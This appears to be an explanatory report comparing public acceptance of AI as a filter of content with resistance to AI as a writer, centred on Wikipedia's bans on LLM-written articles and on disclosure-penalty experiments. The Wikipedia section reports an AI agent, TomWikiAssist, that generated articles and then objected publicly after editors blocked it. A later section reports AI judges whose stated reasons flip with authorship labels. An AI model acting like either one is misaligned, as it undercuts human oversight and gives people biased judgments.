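# Why AI Is Accepted as a Filter of Content but Resisted as Its Author

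## What filtering and writing are, and how a machine does each

Software now filters most of what most people read. Email services sort messages into an inbox and a junk folder. Social networks order the posts in a feed, and automated moderation (software that decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules) removes some of them. In the past few years, software has also begun to write much of this material. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, write news summaries, essays, product reviews and answers to questions.

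Machine filters spread for two decades with little public protest, while machine writing met labels, bans and poor ratings almost as soon as it appeared. Wikipedia, for example, has long used machine filters against vandalism but restricts machine writing. In this report, "the asymmetry" means that people accept automation more readily when it filters than when it writes. This raises the questions of why the asymmetry exists and whether a stricter standard for AI writing than for AI filtering can be justified.

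The claim that people accept AI more readily as a filter than as an author also needs testing. In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School describes a "trust deficit" towards automated moderation in studies published since 2022. The lack of protest against filters may mean only that people do not notice them, since recipients never see the messages that are blocked.

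### Gatekeepers and authors

A gatekeeper selects, ranks, blocks or removes items that others have made. An author produces the item itself, whether text, image, sound or answer. Either can be a person or a machine. A newspaper editor and a spam filter are both gatekeepers, and a columnist and a chatbot are both authors.

Gatekeepers can filter content in several ways, some much gentler than others. They can block an item before it reaches its audience, as a mail server does when it refuses a message, or remove it after publication. They can also rank items, which leaves them all available, though most people see only the top. Or they can leave an item in place and attach a label to it. The social network Bluesky relies on labels a good deal. According to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, its moderation service mainly applies nine,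 of which software assigns six, such as "nudity" and "graphic-media", and human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Labelling is a borderline case of filtering, because the gatekeeper adds words of its own to somebody else's post.

The term "gatekeeper" comes from wartime research on food. In 1942 a team under the psychologist Kurt Lewin interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern American town to find out why families ate what they ate. Because families eat most of what is on the table, Lewin focused on how food gets there in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943). It comes through channels such as the shop, the garden, home canning and deliveries. Food "does not move by its own impetus", Lewin wrote, and at each step a gatekeeper lets it through or keeps it out. In every group the team studied, the wife controlled all the channels except gardening. Lewin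 also saw that the forces on an item can reverse once it is past the gate. A high price is a reason not to buy a piece of meat, but after the purchase it is a reason to make sure the family eats it.

David Manning White, a journalism researcher, applied the idea to news. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, reprinted from 1950), he studied a wire editor he called Mr. Gates, who chose national and international stories from the news agencies' telegraph services for a morning paper with a circulation of 30,000. Mr. Gates had about 25 years' experience. For a week in February 1949, he kept every dispatch he rejected and wrote down his reasons after finishing his pages. He received about 11,910 column inches of agency copy that week and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth.

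Mr. Gates marked one story "He's too Red", another "Don't care for suicides", and 16 pieces "Propaganda". White concluded that the choice of news was "highly subjective" and rested on the editor's own experiences, attitudes and expectations. The choices look somewhat less subjective in White's table, where 423 of the notes reject a story as not worth reporting and 910 concern the choice among competing reports, 640 of them because of space or a story's late arrival. The study also covered only one editor for one week, and he supplied his reasons hours after making his choices. Still, it set the method for later work, which was to collect what the gatekeeper rejected as well as what he let through. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The roots of a sociology of news*, recall that the journal introduced it as "one of the first studies of its kind". Mr. Gates also edited the stories and wrote their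 headlines, so this early model of the gatekeeper did a little authoring as well as filtering.

### The spam filter

In White's summary, Lewin argued that either gatekeepers or "impartial rules" govern a gate, so a gate can work without a person at it. Programmers first tried to stop spam with rules, and the spam filter became the first machine gatekeeper that nearly everyone accepted. Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, begin their short history of automated moderation with it in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). They argue that such tools always carried some risk to free expression, but that for a long time companies used them only within narrow limits.

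The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to filter spam before he gave them up. The rules did well at first. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that blocking every message with the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. A false positive is an acceptable item that a filter blocks or removes, and a false negative is an unacceptable item that it lets through. The last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and each stricter rule blocked more of his good mail.

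He then counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. He found clues this way that he would not have thought of. For example, the code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that a certain word appears in 20% of spam and in 1% of good mail. Of 100,000 messages, 50,000 are spam and 10,000 of those contain the word. The other 50,000 are good and 500 of those contain it. A message with the word is therefore spam with probability

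10,000 / (10,000 + 500) ≈ 95%.

If a second word appears in 10% of spam and 1% of good mail, and the two words occur independently within each pile, then both appear in 1,000 of the spam messages and 5 of the good ones. Real words are not quite independent, but the simplification is workable. Of the 1,005 messages containing both words, 99.5% are spam. A filter that blocks messages scoring above 99% would block a message with both words but let through one with only the first.

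That 99% is the threshold, and somebody has to choose it. The second word by itself gives a probability of about 91%, so a filter that scores only the words it finds would treat the same 100,000 messages as follows:

| Threshold | What the filter blocks | Spam caught | Spam let through (false negatives) | Good mail blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | messages with both words | 1,000 | 49,000 | 5 |
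| 95% | messages with the first word | 10,000 | 40,000 | 500 |
| 90% | messages with either word | 14,000 | 36,000 | 995 |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% catches fourteen times as much spam and blocks 199 times as much good mail. If the evidence stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Using more words as evidence, or words that better distinguish spam from good mail, can reduce both.

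The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad each error is. If a message is 99% likely to be spam, blocking it carries a 1% risk of losing good mail, and letting it in carries a 99% chance of a nuisance. A 99% threshold therefore suits someone who thinks losing a good message is 99 times as bad as receiving a spam, and a 90% threshold suits someone who thinks it is nine times as bad. Graham set his threshold at 90% and wrote that for most users losing real mail is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, which is nearly the same ratio. The base rate, or the overall share of mail that is spam, also matters. If only a tenth of mail were spam, the first word in the example would indicate spam with a probability of 69% instead of 95%.

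Graham's real filter combined the fifteen words in each message that gave the strongest evidence either way, for spam or for legitimate mail. To guard against false positives, he counted every occurrence of a word in good mail twice. Nearly all messages scored close to 0 or 1, so he found that the exact threshold hardly mattered. Researchers had published the same basic method in 1998, but the better of two early filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03% false positives. His figures come from his own mail, and he recommended that each user's filter likewise learn from that user's mail. Each user would have one button for ordinary deletion and another for deleting as spam, and the filter would learn from the second. Recipients would therefore set the filter's standard, which few later automated filters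 allow them to do.

### From keyword rules to written policies

Platforms that moderate public posts went through a similar sequence, starting with keyword blacklists and software that matches uploads against known illegal images. Next came trained classifiers, descendants of Graham's filter that use far more elaborate statistics. People label thousands of posts as acceptable or not, and the software learns to separate the two groups. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, but infers it from the examples, so changing the rules requires new labels and new training. LLMs added a further step, because the platform can give them the rules themselves. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to join an instruction, the text of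 the policy and the post into one input and have the model return a probability that the post breaks the policy. The paper's sample input also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, so the model takes the poster into account as well as the post.

These policies are a lot for a human moderator to remember. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's and more than 26,000 in that of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They also found that a policy's wording partly determines how much a model flags, as the threshold does in a spam filter. When the models were given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging.

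The same trade-off between errors appeared when Majumdar and colleagues compared the models with Bluesky's own system on 1,000 random posts. Everything Bluesky's system flagged was a real violation, but it found only 12% of the violations. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, found 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable. These percentages are rough because they are based on only about 27 violations (2.7% of the posts), as judged by the researchers themselves.

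A written policy controls a model's decisions less firmly than it appears to. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in wording or presentation can alter the decision on an unchanged post. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the platform's rules rank below the instructions of the company that built the model, and that a post can itself contain text designed to mislead the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its policy-reading models are slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat them. It therefore uses small classifiers to select the material that the larger model should check.

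So the older methods are still used underneath the new one. Classifiers screen content first on almost all the major platforms, as Neumann and colleagues describe, and people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. That human share is shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would bring more advanced AI into enforcement over the next few years. By June, it aimed to have AI do more than 90% of review for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

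### How the same model writes

An LLM produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To train the model, developers first have it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then adjust it with examples and ratings so that its continuations become useful answers. The model doesn't need to retrieve finished sentences, so its text can be new and fluent but also false.

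The same machinery can filter. Given a policy, a post and a request for a one-word verdict, the model produces the verdict as its next token. The probability it gives to the token for "violation" can then be compared with a threshold, as the spam probability was in Graham's filter. Graham remarked in 2002 that a filter that worked on pairs of words would in effect be a simple text generator "running in reverse". A program can use a table of which words tend to follow which in spam to generate more spam or to measure how spam-like an existing message is.

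With LLMs, the same kind of model can do both jobs. The moderation models that OpenAI released in 2025 are adapted from its general text-writing models, and they write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. The difference is that when a model writes, the public reads its words, whereas when it filters, it decides which of other people's words they see.

A language model has many of the same faults whether it filters or writes. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists bias, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks of LLM moderation. Bias and hallucination are also common complaints about LLM writing. If people resisted AI as an author only because of these faults, they ought to resist it as a filter too.

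## Wikipedia and other communities that use machine filters and restrict machine writing

The volunteers who run the English-language Wikipedia have made decisions about AI as both filter and author, mostly in archived public discussions. Since 2010 they have let a neural network undo edits with no person involved. In March 2026 they prohibited using LLMs to write articles. This looks like a very clear example of the asymmetry, but the editors' reasons and some much older machine writing on the site complicate it.

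### Machines that undo edits

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so vandalism (deliberately abusive, false or nonsensical editing) has always been a problem. People patrol a public list of recent changes and undo the damage. Since 2002 Wikipedia has also allowed bots, programs that edit automatically, if a person approves and supervises each one. The first ClueBot, launched in 2007, looked for vandalism with simple rules. Its 2010 successor, ClueBot NG, uses a neural network trained on past examples. Wikipedia's filters thus moved from rules to statistics, as Graham's spam filter had.

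ClueBot NG's operators set its threshold by choosing the false positive rate they will accept, which in November 2010 was 0.25%. One operator wrote on Wikipedia's trial page for the bot, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), that editors generally considered this "an acceptable price for eliminating over 50% of vandalism". If 5,000 of every 100,000 edits were vandalism (an invented figure) and the 0.25% were a share of the good edits, the bot would rightly undo at least 2,500 edits and wrongly undo about 240, so up to 9% of its reverts would be mistakes.

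Those mistakes are easy to fix. The old version stays in the article's history, where anyone can restore it, and the bot's edit summaries include a link for reporting a false positive. On the trial page, an editor complained of two bad reverts and the operator answered 11 minutes later. The operator pointed out that one of the reverted edits was poor and shared traits with vandalism, and expected odder errors to become very rare as the training data grew.

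Wikipedia editors' acceptance of ClueBot NG is also better informed than email users' acceptance of spam filters, because every revert is public. Human patrollers have left messages congratulating anti-vandalism bots on their speed and accuracy. By one 2013 estimate, vandalism would have stayed in articles about twice as long without ClueBot.

A project led by Aaron Halfaker introduced a second tool, ORES, in late 2015. It scores edits and leaves the decision to others. Wikimedia Phabricator's *More better model information and threshold optimizations*, a page from the developers' task tracker, gives an example for the model that estimates whether an English Wikipedia edit is damaging. At a threshold of 0.148, the model flags about 26% of all edits, and these include about 91% of the damaging ones. A low threshold suits this use because a patroller can check a false positive at a glance and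 the edit stays in place. ClueBot NG reverts edits without human review, so it needs a much stricter threshold.

Editors have not welcomed every use of AI in filtering, however. In 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, proposed using AI to give people tailored feedback when reviewers reject their drafts. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) reports that editors turned the idea down after ChatGPT failed a basic policy test and suggested sources that do not exist. The AI was meant to help with reviewing drafts, but it would have done so by writing, and it made the same kinds of errors that LLM-written articles contain.

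### From "too harsh" to a ban

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Within a week, Wikipedia contributor Richard Knipel had used it to draft a new article, "Artwork title", which still exists. The community discussed a ban in 2023 but judged it "too harsh" because the tools made editors more productive. Some experienced editors found them useful for starting drafts.

Machine-written articles then became common enough to measure. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks and Eggert (2024) set AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, to flag only 1% of articles older than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. If new human-written articles resemble the old ones, at most about a fifth of those flags are false alarms. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their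 subjects or took a side on a controversial topic.

Wikipedia's editors next clashed with the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, which began testing AI-generated summaries of articles in June 2025. Editors called the feature a "ghastly idea", and the foundation halted it the same month. In August the English Wikipedia community adopted a faster way to delete machine-written articles. Deletion normally takes a week of discussion, but administrators may now delete an unreviewed LLM page at once if it shows certain signs. carwilb's *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists these as text addressed to the chatbot's user, nonexistent references and nonsensical citations. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the argument for the rule, which is that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles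 as quickly as people can generate them.

On November 24, 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline that editors should not use LLMs to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles. German Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when its editors voted 208 to 108 for a general ban. The English edition adopted its own ban on March 20, by 40 votes to 2 according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Such a large majority was new. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) quotes an editor who said the mood had shifted over the previous months from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

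The English ban has two exceptions. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs), editors may ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that the translator must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct.

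These exceptions are narrow. In Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors interpret copy-editing as fixing spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally splitting a long sentence. Rephrasing a passage counts as rewriting, which the ban covers. Editors may still ask an LLM to write an outline, find contradictions within an article, or critique a paragraph. In one demonstration that carwilb describes, an editor had GPT-5 check each day's featured article for mistakes, and it suggested 56 over a month. The ban therefore lets editors use an LLM to critique a paragraph but not use the same LLM to rewrite it.

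The German rules are similar for translation and spelling but also cover discussion pages. Even some supporters found this excessive, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The rules allow AI images only in exceptional cases, such as to illustrate an article about image generators.

### What the editors argued

The main objection to LLM text concerns verifiability, Wikipedia's requirement that readers can check each claim against a published source. LLMs sometimes invent references, but a real reference that does not contain the claim is harder to catch. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that chatbots frequently produce this second kind of error. Its earlier post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reports that a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from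 the nonprofit's programs, about 6%, for LLM text.

Editors who wrote the information page illustrate the danger with an invented animal, the "greater-toothed pademelon". When a prompt said that it lived in wildlife preserves in Queensland, Google's Gemini repeated the claim and added that the animal was shy and nocturnal, details that belong to a real relative. The example is probably out of date for the best current models, but the editors' broader argument depends less on the error rate. They reason that readers who check a few sentences and find them correct will trust the rest, and that an article that is 90% right is still a serious problem for an encyclopedia.

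The second objection is that volunteers may need hours to check an article that a chatbot writes in seconds. One article reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes how reports about LLM use were overwhelming editors by early 2026. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day". After editors blocked the agent, it published blog posts objecting. One of them, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, defended the edits by saying they cited verifiable sources, but somebody would have had to check that claim even if it was true.

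Some supporters simply want people to write Wikipedia. Barkeep49, an editor who wrote an early essay on the site's AI problems, told Adair that it is "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans" and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. Better models could resolve the complaint about verifiability and might reduce the checking, but they would not change Barkeep49's preference.

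Only two people voted against the English ban. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, from the AI-written news site The Slop News, reports an argument from that side by an editor called GreenLipstickLesbian, who objected that the rule rewards people for lying about their use of AI. The objection has some force. Wikipedia asks editors to mention LLM use in their edit summaries, and an editor who does so for a generated paragraph now admits to breaking a rule, while one who stays silent may never be challenged. However, the information page mentions editors with many AI-written articles who admit it when asked, so the incentive to lie does not work on everyone.

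In the German debate, critics pointed out that detection is unreliable. In 2023 Knipel and Andrew Lih, another longtime contributor, feared that Wikipedia was developing a "knee-jerk resistance to change". Beutler Ink quotes Jacobs, a defender of TomWikiAssist, who thought the editors were "quite disoriented and terrified" of it. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the ban but found it too weak.

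### How far a detector's score counts

Wikipedia editors also use machine filters to find banned machine writing. The site's edit filter, which compares edits with a list of conditions, has checked for signs of AI-generated text since December 5, 2025, and for citations that may come from a chatbot since September 16, 2026.

On September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia began warning people who paste text from a chatbot, and the other editions followed on October 8. The software detects traces that chatbots leave in copied text, rather than judging style. It shows the user a notice about possible AI-generated content, and the user chooses whether to keep the text or remove it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, the developers expected the tool to miss some text because the traces keep changing, but thought it worthwhile because it would usefully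 slow newcomers down and alert experienced editors. One volunteer found in testing that the usual way of pasting on a phone did not trigger the warning. Another observed that many people who use LLMs on English Wikipedia are not fluent or confident enough to write English unaided, and suggested pointing them to the Wikipedia in their own language.

None of these tools removes an article on its own, and a detector's score cannot settle a case. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing advises editors not to rely solely on detectors, which do better than chance but make a fair number of errors. It also advises them not to trust their own judgment too much. Under the English guideline, stylistic signs alone cannot justify sanctions, because some people write like LLMs. Editors on German Wikipedia may block someone only on very clear evidence.

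This is much more caution than they require of ClueBot NG, which reverts edits without human approval. The difference is probably that the bot's mistakes are easier to see. Anyone can usually tell from a reverted edit whether it was vandalism, but nobody can tell from a paragraph alone whether a person or a model wrote it, so a wrong accusation is hard to disprove. The penalty can also be worse, since the accused may lose the right to edit.

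According to the information page, however, once editors are nearly certain that an LLM wrote something, they may remove it without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants the text back has to show that it complies. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content extends this to an editor's past work. Others may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one if the person is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or if a public discussion has approved the removal. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that are very likely AI-generated, and a blocked editor must have had time to appeal. Anyone may restore the text but must take responsibility for it and check it against its sources.

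Wiki Education has a gentler procedure. It runs its participants' edits through the detector Pangram and treats a high score as a reason for a person to check the text, not as proof that AI wrote it. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the source passage that supports it. If the participant can do this, the text may go back. The share of student text that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after Wiki Education introduced these measures that autumn. The organisation says it cannot measure how much AI text the detector misses, so some of the fall may come from students who have learned to disguise it.

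### Machine writing that Wikipedia accepted

Machine writing on Wikipedia is twenty years older than ChatGPT. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned US census data into short articles about American towns, and it started the vast majority of the site's town, city and county articles. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish developer, wrote Lsjbot to produce short articles on a far larger scale, about species and about places such as rivers and mountains. When the Swedish edition reached a million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had written 454,000 of them. By January 2019 it had created 9.5 million articles, about two thirds of them in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines and the native language of Johansson's wife. A year later, the ten most active editors on the Cebuano Wikipedia were all bots.

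If Wikipedians objected to machine authors as such, one would expect them to have banned these bots. The most important difference between the bots and an LLM is probably that each bot filled in a template from a database. Every figure in a rambot article came from a census table, where a reader could look it up. The database may be wrong, but a program of this kind does not make up a population or cite a real source for a claim the source does not contain. A fault in the template appears in every article, and running the bot again can repair them all. An LLM's errors differ from one sentence to the next, so each sentence has to be checked separately.

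The bots also operated openly. Wikipedia's rules made someone responsible for each bot, and each bot's articles all appeared under its own account, so editors could find the articles later if they changed their minds. LLM text comes in through many ordinary accounts, often without disclosure.

The exceptions to the 2026 ban fit this explanation, because a copy-editor or translator starts from an existing text and can compare the result with it line by line. The summaries rejected in 2025 fit less well, because each would have condensed an article that was one click away. Critics of the summaries worried about hallucinations and readers' trust in the whole site, and they would have had to monitor machine text they had never asked for.

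Lsjbot's later history shows that traceable text can lose support too. Critics complained that its short articles lacked meaningful content and a human touch. Johansson replied that without the bot, young, white, male nerds would write most articles, which would reflect their interests. The bot still stopped creating articles in Swedish, where Johansson found that "opinions shifted", and in Waray, another Philippine language, whose editors could not agree about automatic articles. The English community was also arguing about mass-produced articles before ChatGPT. *Closing statement for Article Creation at Scale RFC* (RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor, 2022) summed up a long discussion on November 4, 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Participants had rejected a special noticeboard for mass creation and ranked several options for the sources that such articles should need.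 Some of today's hostility to LLM articles is therefore an older dislike of articles that are created faster than volunteers can maintain them.

### AskHistorians and arXiv

Other communities also use machine filters while restricting machine writing. On AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer questions about history, moderators delete answers that lack depth or sources, whoever wrote them, and forbid answers written by AI. Yet Reddit's moderators have long relied on AutoModerator, a program that removes posts according to rules they write themselves, so they control what their filter does, as Wikipedia's editors do.

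On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month, whether or not AI wrote them. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv described the cap as a stopgap response to AI. The cap doesn't require arXiv to detect AI writing or accuse anyone of using it, so it avoids the problem of proof that Wikipedia faces. But a careful scientist with three finished papers has to hold one back, while someone else can submit two careless papers written by a model.

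## How strongly people mark down AI writing, and why

Wikipedia's editors restrict AI writing partly because they have to check it. Most readers of a poem or a news story don't check what they read, but they also tend to rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it. To measure this, researchers give two groups the same text, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that AI did, and compare the ratings. Only the label differs, so it must explain any difference larger than chance. The drop in ratings is called the disclosure penalty.

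### One text, two labels

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people on how an AI label changes ratings of writing. Most of the texts were poems and short stories written by ChatGPT. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Lit bots beware*, an announcement from Berg's university, the University of Michigan. A drop of that size would lower a story's score from 5 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

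The penalty is small, but none of the changes tested in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reliably reduced it. The researchers switched between poetry and prose, between first and third person, and between stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. They also had people read an article about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, and gave the AI a name and a gender. The name and gender seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment, but two repeats did not show that effect.

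Presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and AI did not help either. The last experiment used five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, so people had almost certainly written them without AI. Readers who believed that AI had written the stories rated them lower, and readers who believed that a person had written them with AI rated them just as low.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the writer. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. One creator LeeYouk interviewed makes finance posts for Instagram and uses AI to stretch images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this, fearing that viewers would think AI had made the whole post and scroll past. An opponent of Wikipedia's ban similarly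 argued that such rules reward people who hide their use of AI.

The participants in the 16 experiments came from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology, so other readers may react differently. Raj also told Dolan that the experiments cannot show how good AI writing is, because they kept each text the same and changed only what people believed about it.

The same bias appears in visual art, where its size depends on what researchers measure. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found small negative effects on what viewers perceive (six studies) and on their emotions and liking (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they find in a work (26 studies). The results varied widely between studies, and the size of the bias differed with the viewers' age and the style of the art. De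 Rooij takes the age difference as a sign of a generational shift and doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art.

### Readers who do not know the author

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how AI writing does without a label as well as with one. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4, one of the best models when the project began in 2024, retell the anecdote in the same styles. Then 556 people chose which of two texts better matched a given style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

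| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version slightly more often than Queneau's. Moving the human label from one text to the other shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points (61.5 minus 47.8).

Some of that shift may come from respect for Queneau, because the label included his name as well as identifying the text as human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found much the same gap, but they tested only AI models. The task was also to choose which text fitted a style, and a reader could think GPT-4 wrote the better sonnet and still enjoy Queneau's more.

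People paid less attention to the label when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise was a lipogram that had to leave out the letter "e". Queneau's translator kept to the rule, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human-written. The samples are small, but AI models moved the other way, choosing GPT-4's version 11 times out of 38 with correct labels and 23 times out of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. One model's output justified the choice on the grounds that the text effectively left out the letter "e".

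Over all 30 styles, the 13 AI models favoured the human label by 34.3 points on average, two and a half times as much as people did, and every model leaned the same way. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's writing and the gap was 25.8 points. The reasons the models gave often changed with the label. They praised the phonetic spelling of the human-written Cockney version as authentic when it was labelled correctly, but when the same version was labelled as AI writing, one model called it "nearly incomprehensible". In about a third of 5,846 paired judgments, swapping the labels changed the model's choice.

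Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training text and from the human preferences that developers tune them on. Companies already use models to grade essays and screen job applications. If the bias carries over to that work, the models may mark down people who disclose that AI helped them write.

### How much AI, and in what kind of writing

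In most of these experiments, readers learn only that AI wrote or helped with a text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) also told them how much. They asked 261 people in Japan to read six kinds of text, such as encyclopedia entries and letters to friends, and to rate the author's trustworthiness, competence, goodwill and likability. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o had actually written all of the texts, apart from small corrections.

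Readers' opinions of the author fell on every measure as AI's disclosed share of the work rose. Their trust in the author and liking for them fell further for letters and other personal messages than for factual texts, though their opinion of the author's competence fell less. Learning that AI had not been involved could raise readers' opinion of an author. One reader who believed a person had written a whole report unaided called the author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere".

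The readers explained their changes of opinion in 929 usable comments. The researchers sorted 532 of these into five kinds of complaint, and the counts differ sharply between kinds of writing:

| Kind of writing | Author less credible | Style mechanical | Too little effort | Wrong place for AI | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (encyclopedia entry, news report) | 39 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
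| Analytical (essay, policy report) | 37 | 22 | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| Reflective (diary, thoughts on a career) | 28 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Imaginative (fiction, prose poem) | 15 | 27 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasive (campaign speech, apology) | 18 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Personal (thank-you letter, email to a friend) | 7 | 21 | 10 | 29 | 22 |
| All | 144 | 132 | 103 | 82 | 71 |

For factual and analytical writing, readers mostly doubted that the author knew the subject or had checked the facts, which is close to the Wikipedia editors' concern about verifiability. For personal letters, they mostly thought that AI did not belong in them. One reader wrote that even a little AI in an apology letter made its sincerity doubtful.

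The complaints about style are harder to trust. The readers had rated the same words before they heard about AI, so the disclosure probably prompted some of these complaints. Asking for ratings before and after the disclosure also makes the researchers' aim fairly obvious, which may have exaggerated the drop in ratings.

The other 397 comments were neutral or favourable. The most common theme overall, with 183 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately as an assistant. About two thirds of these comments concerned texts with a disclosed AI share below 50%. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

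This seems to conflict with Raj and colleagues' finding that readers penalize AI-assisted writing as much as fully AI-written work. One likely reason is that the Japanese readers could see exactly which sentences AI had supposedly touched, while people who see only a label have to guess how much AI did and may overestimate it. According to LeeYouk, Altay and Gilardi linked distrust of AI-labeled headlines to the assumption that AI had done everything.

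### What people accept in the news

Surveys ask people about AI writing in general, without a text in front of them, and the answers are much more negative. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The average shares who were comfortable with each kind of news were:

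| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by people | 62% |
| Mostly by people, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

The survey's 50-point gap between wholly human and wholly AI news and the experiments' 6% drop in ratings measure different things. People in the experiments said how much they liked a story they had just read, while survey respondents judged a practice and could take into account mistakes, dishonest publishers or anything else they associate with AI news. Only 33% believed that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

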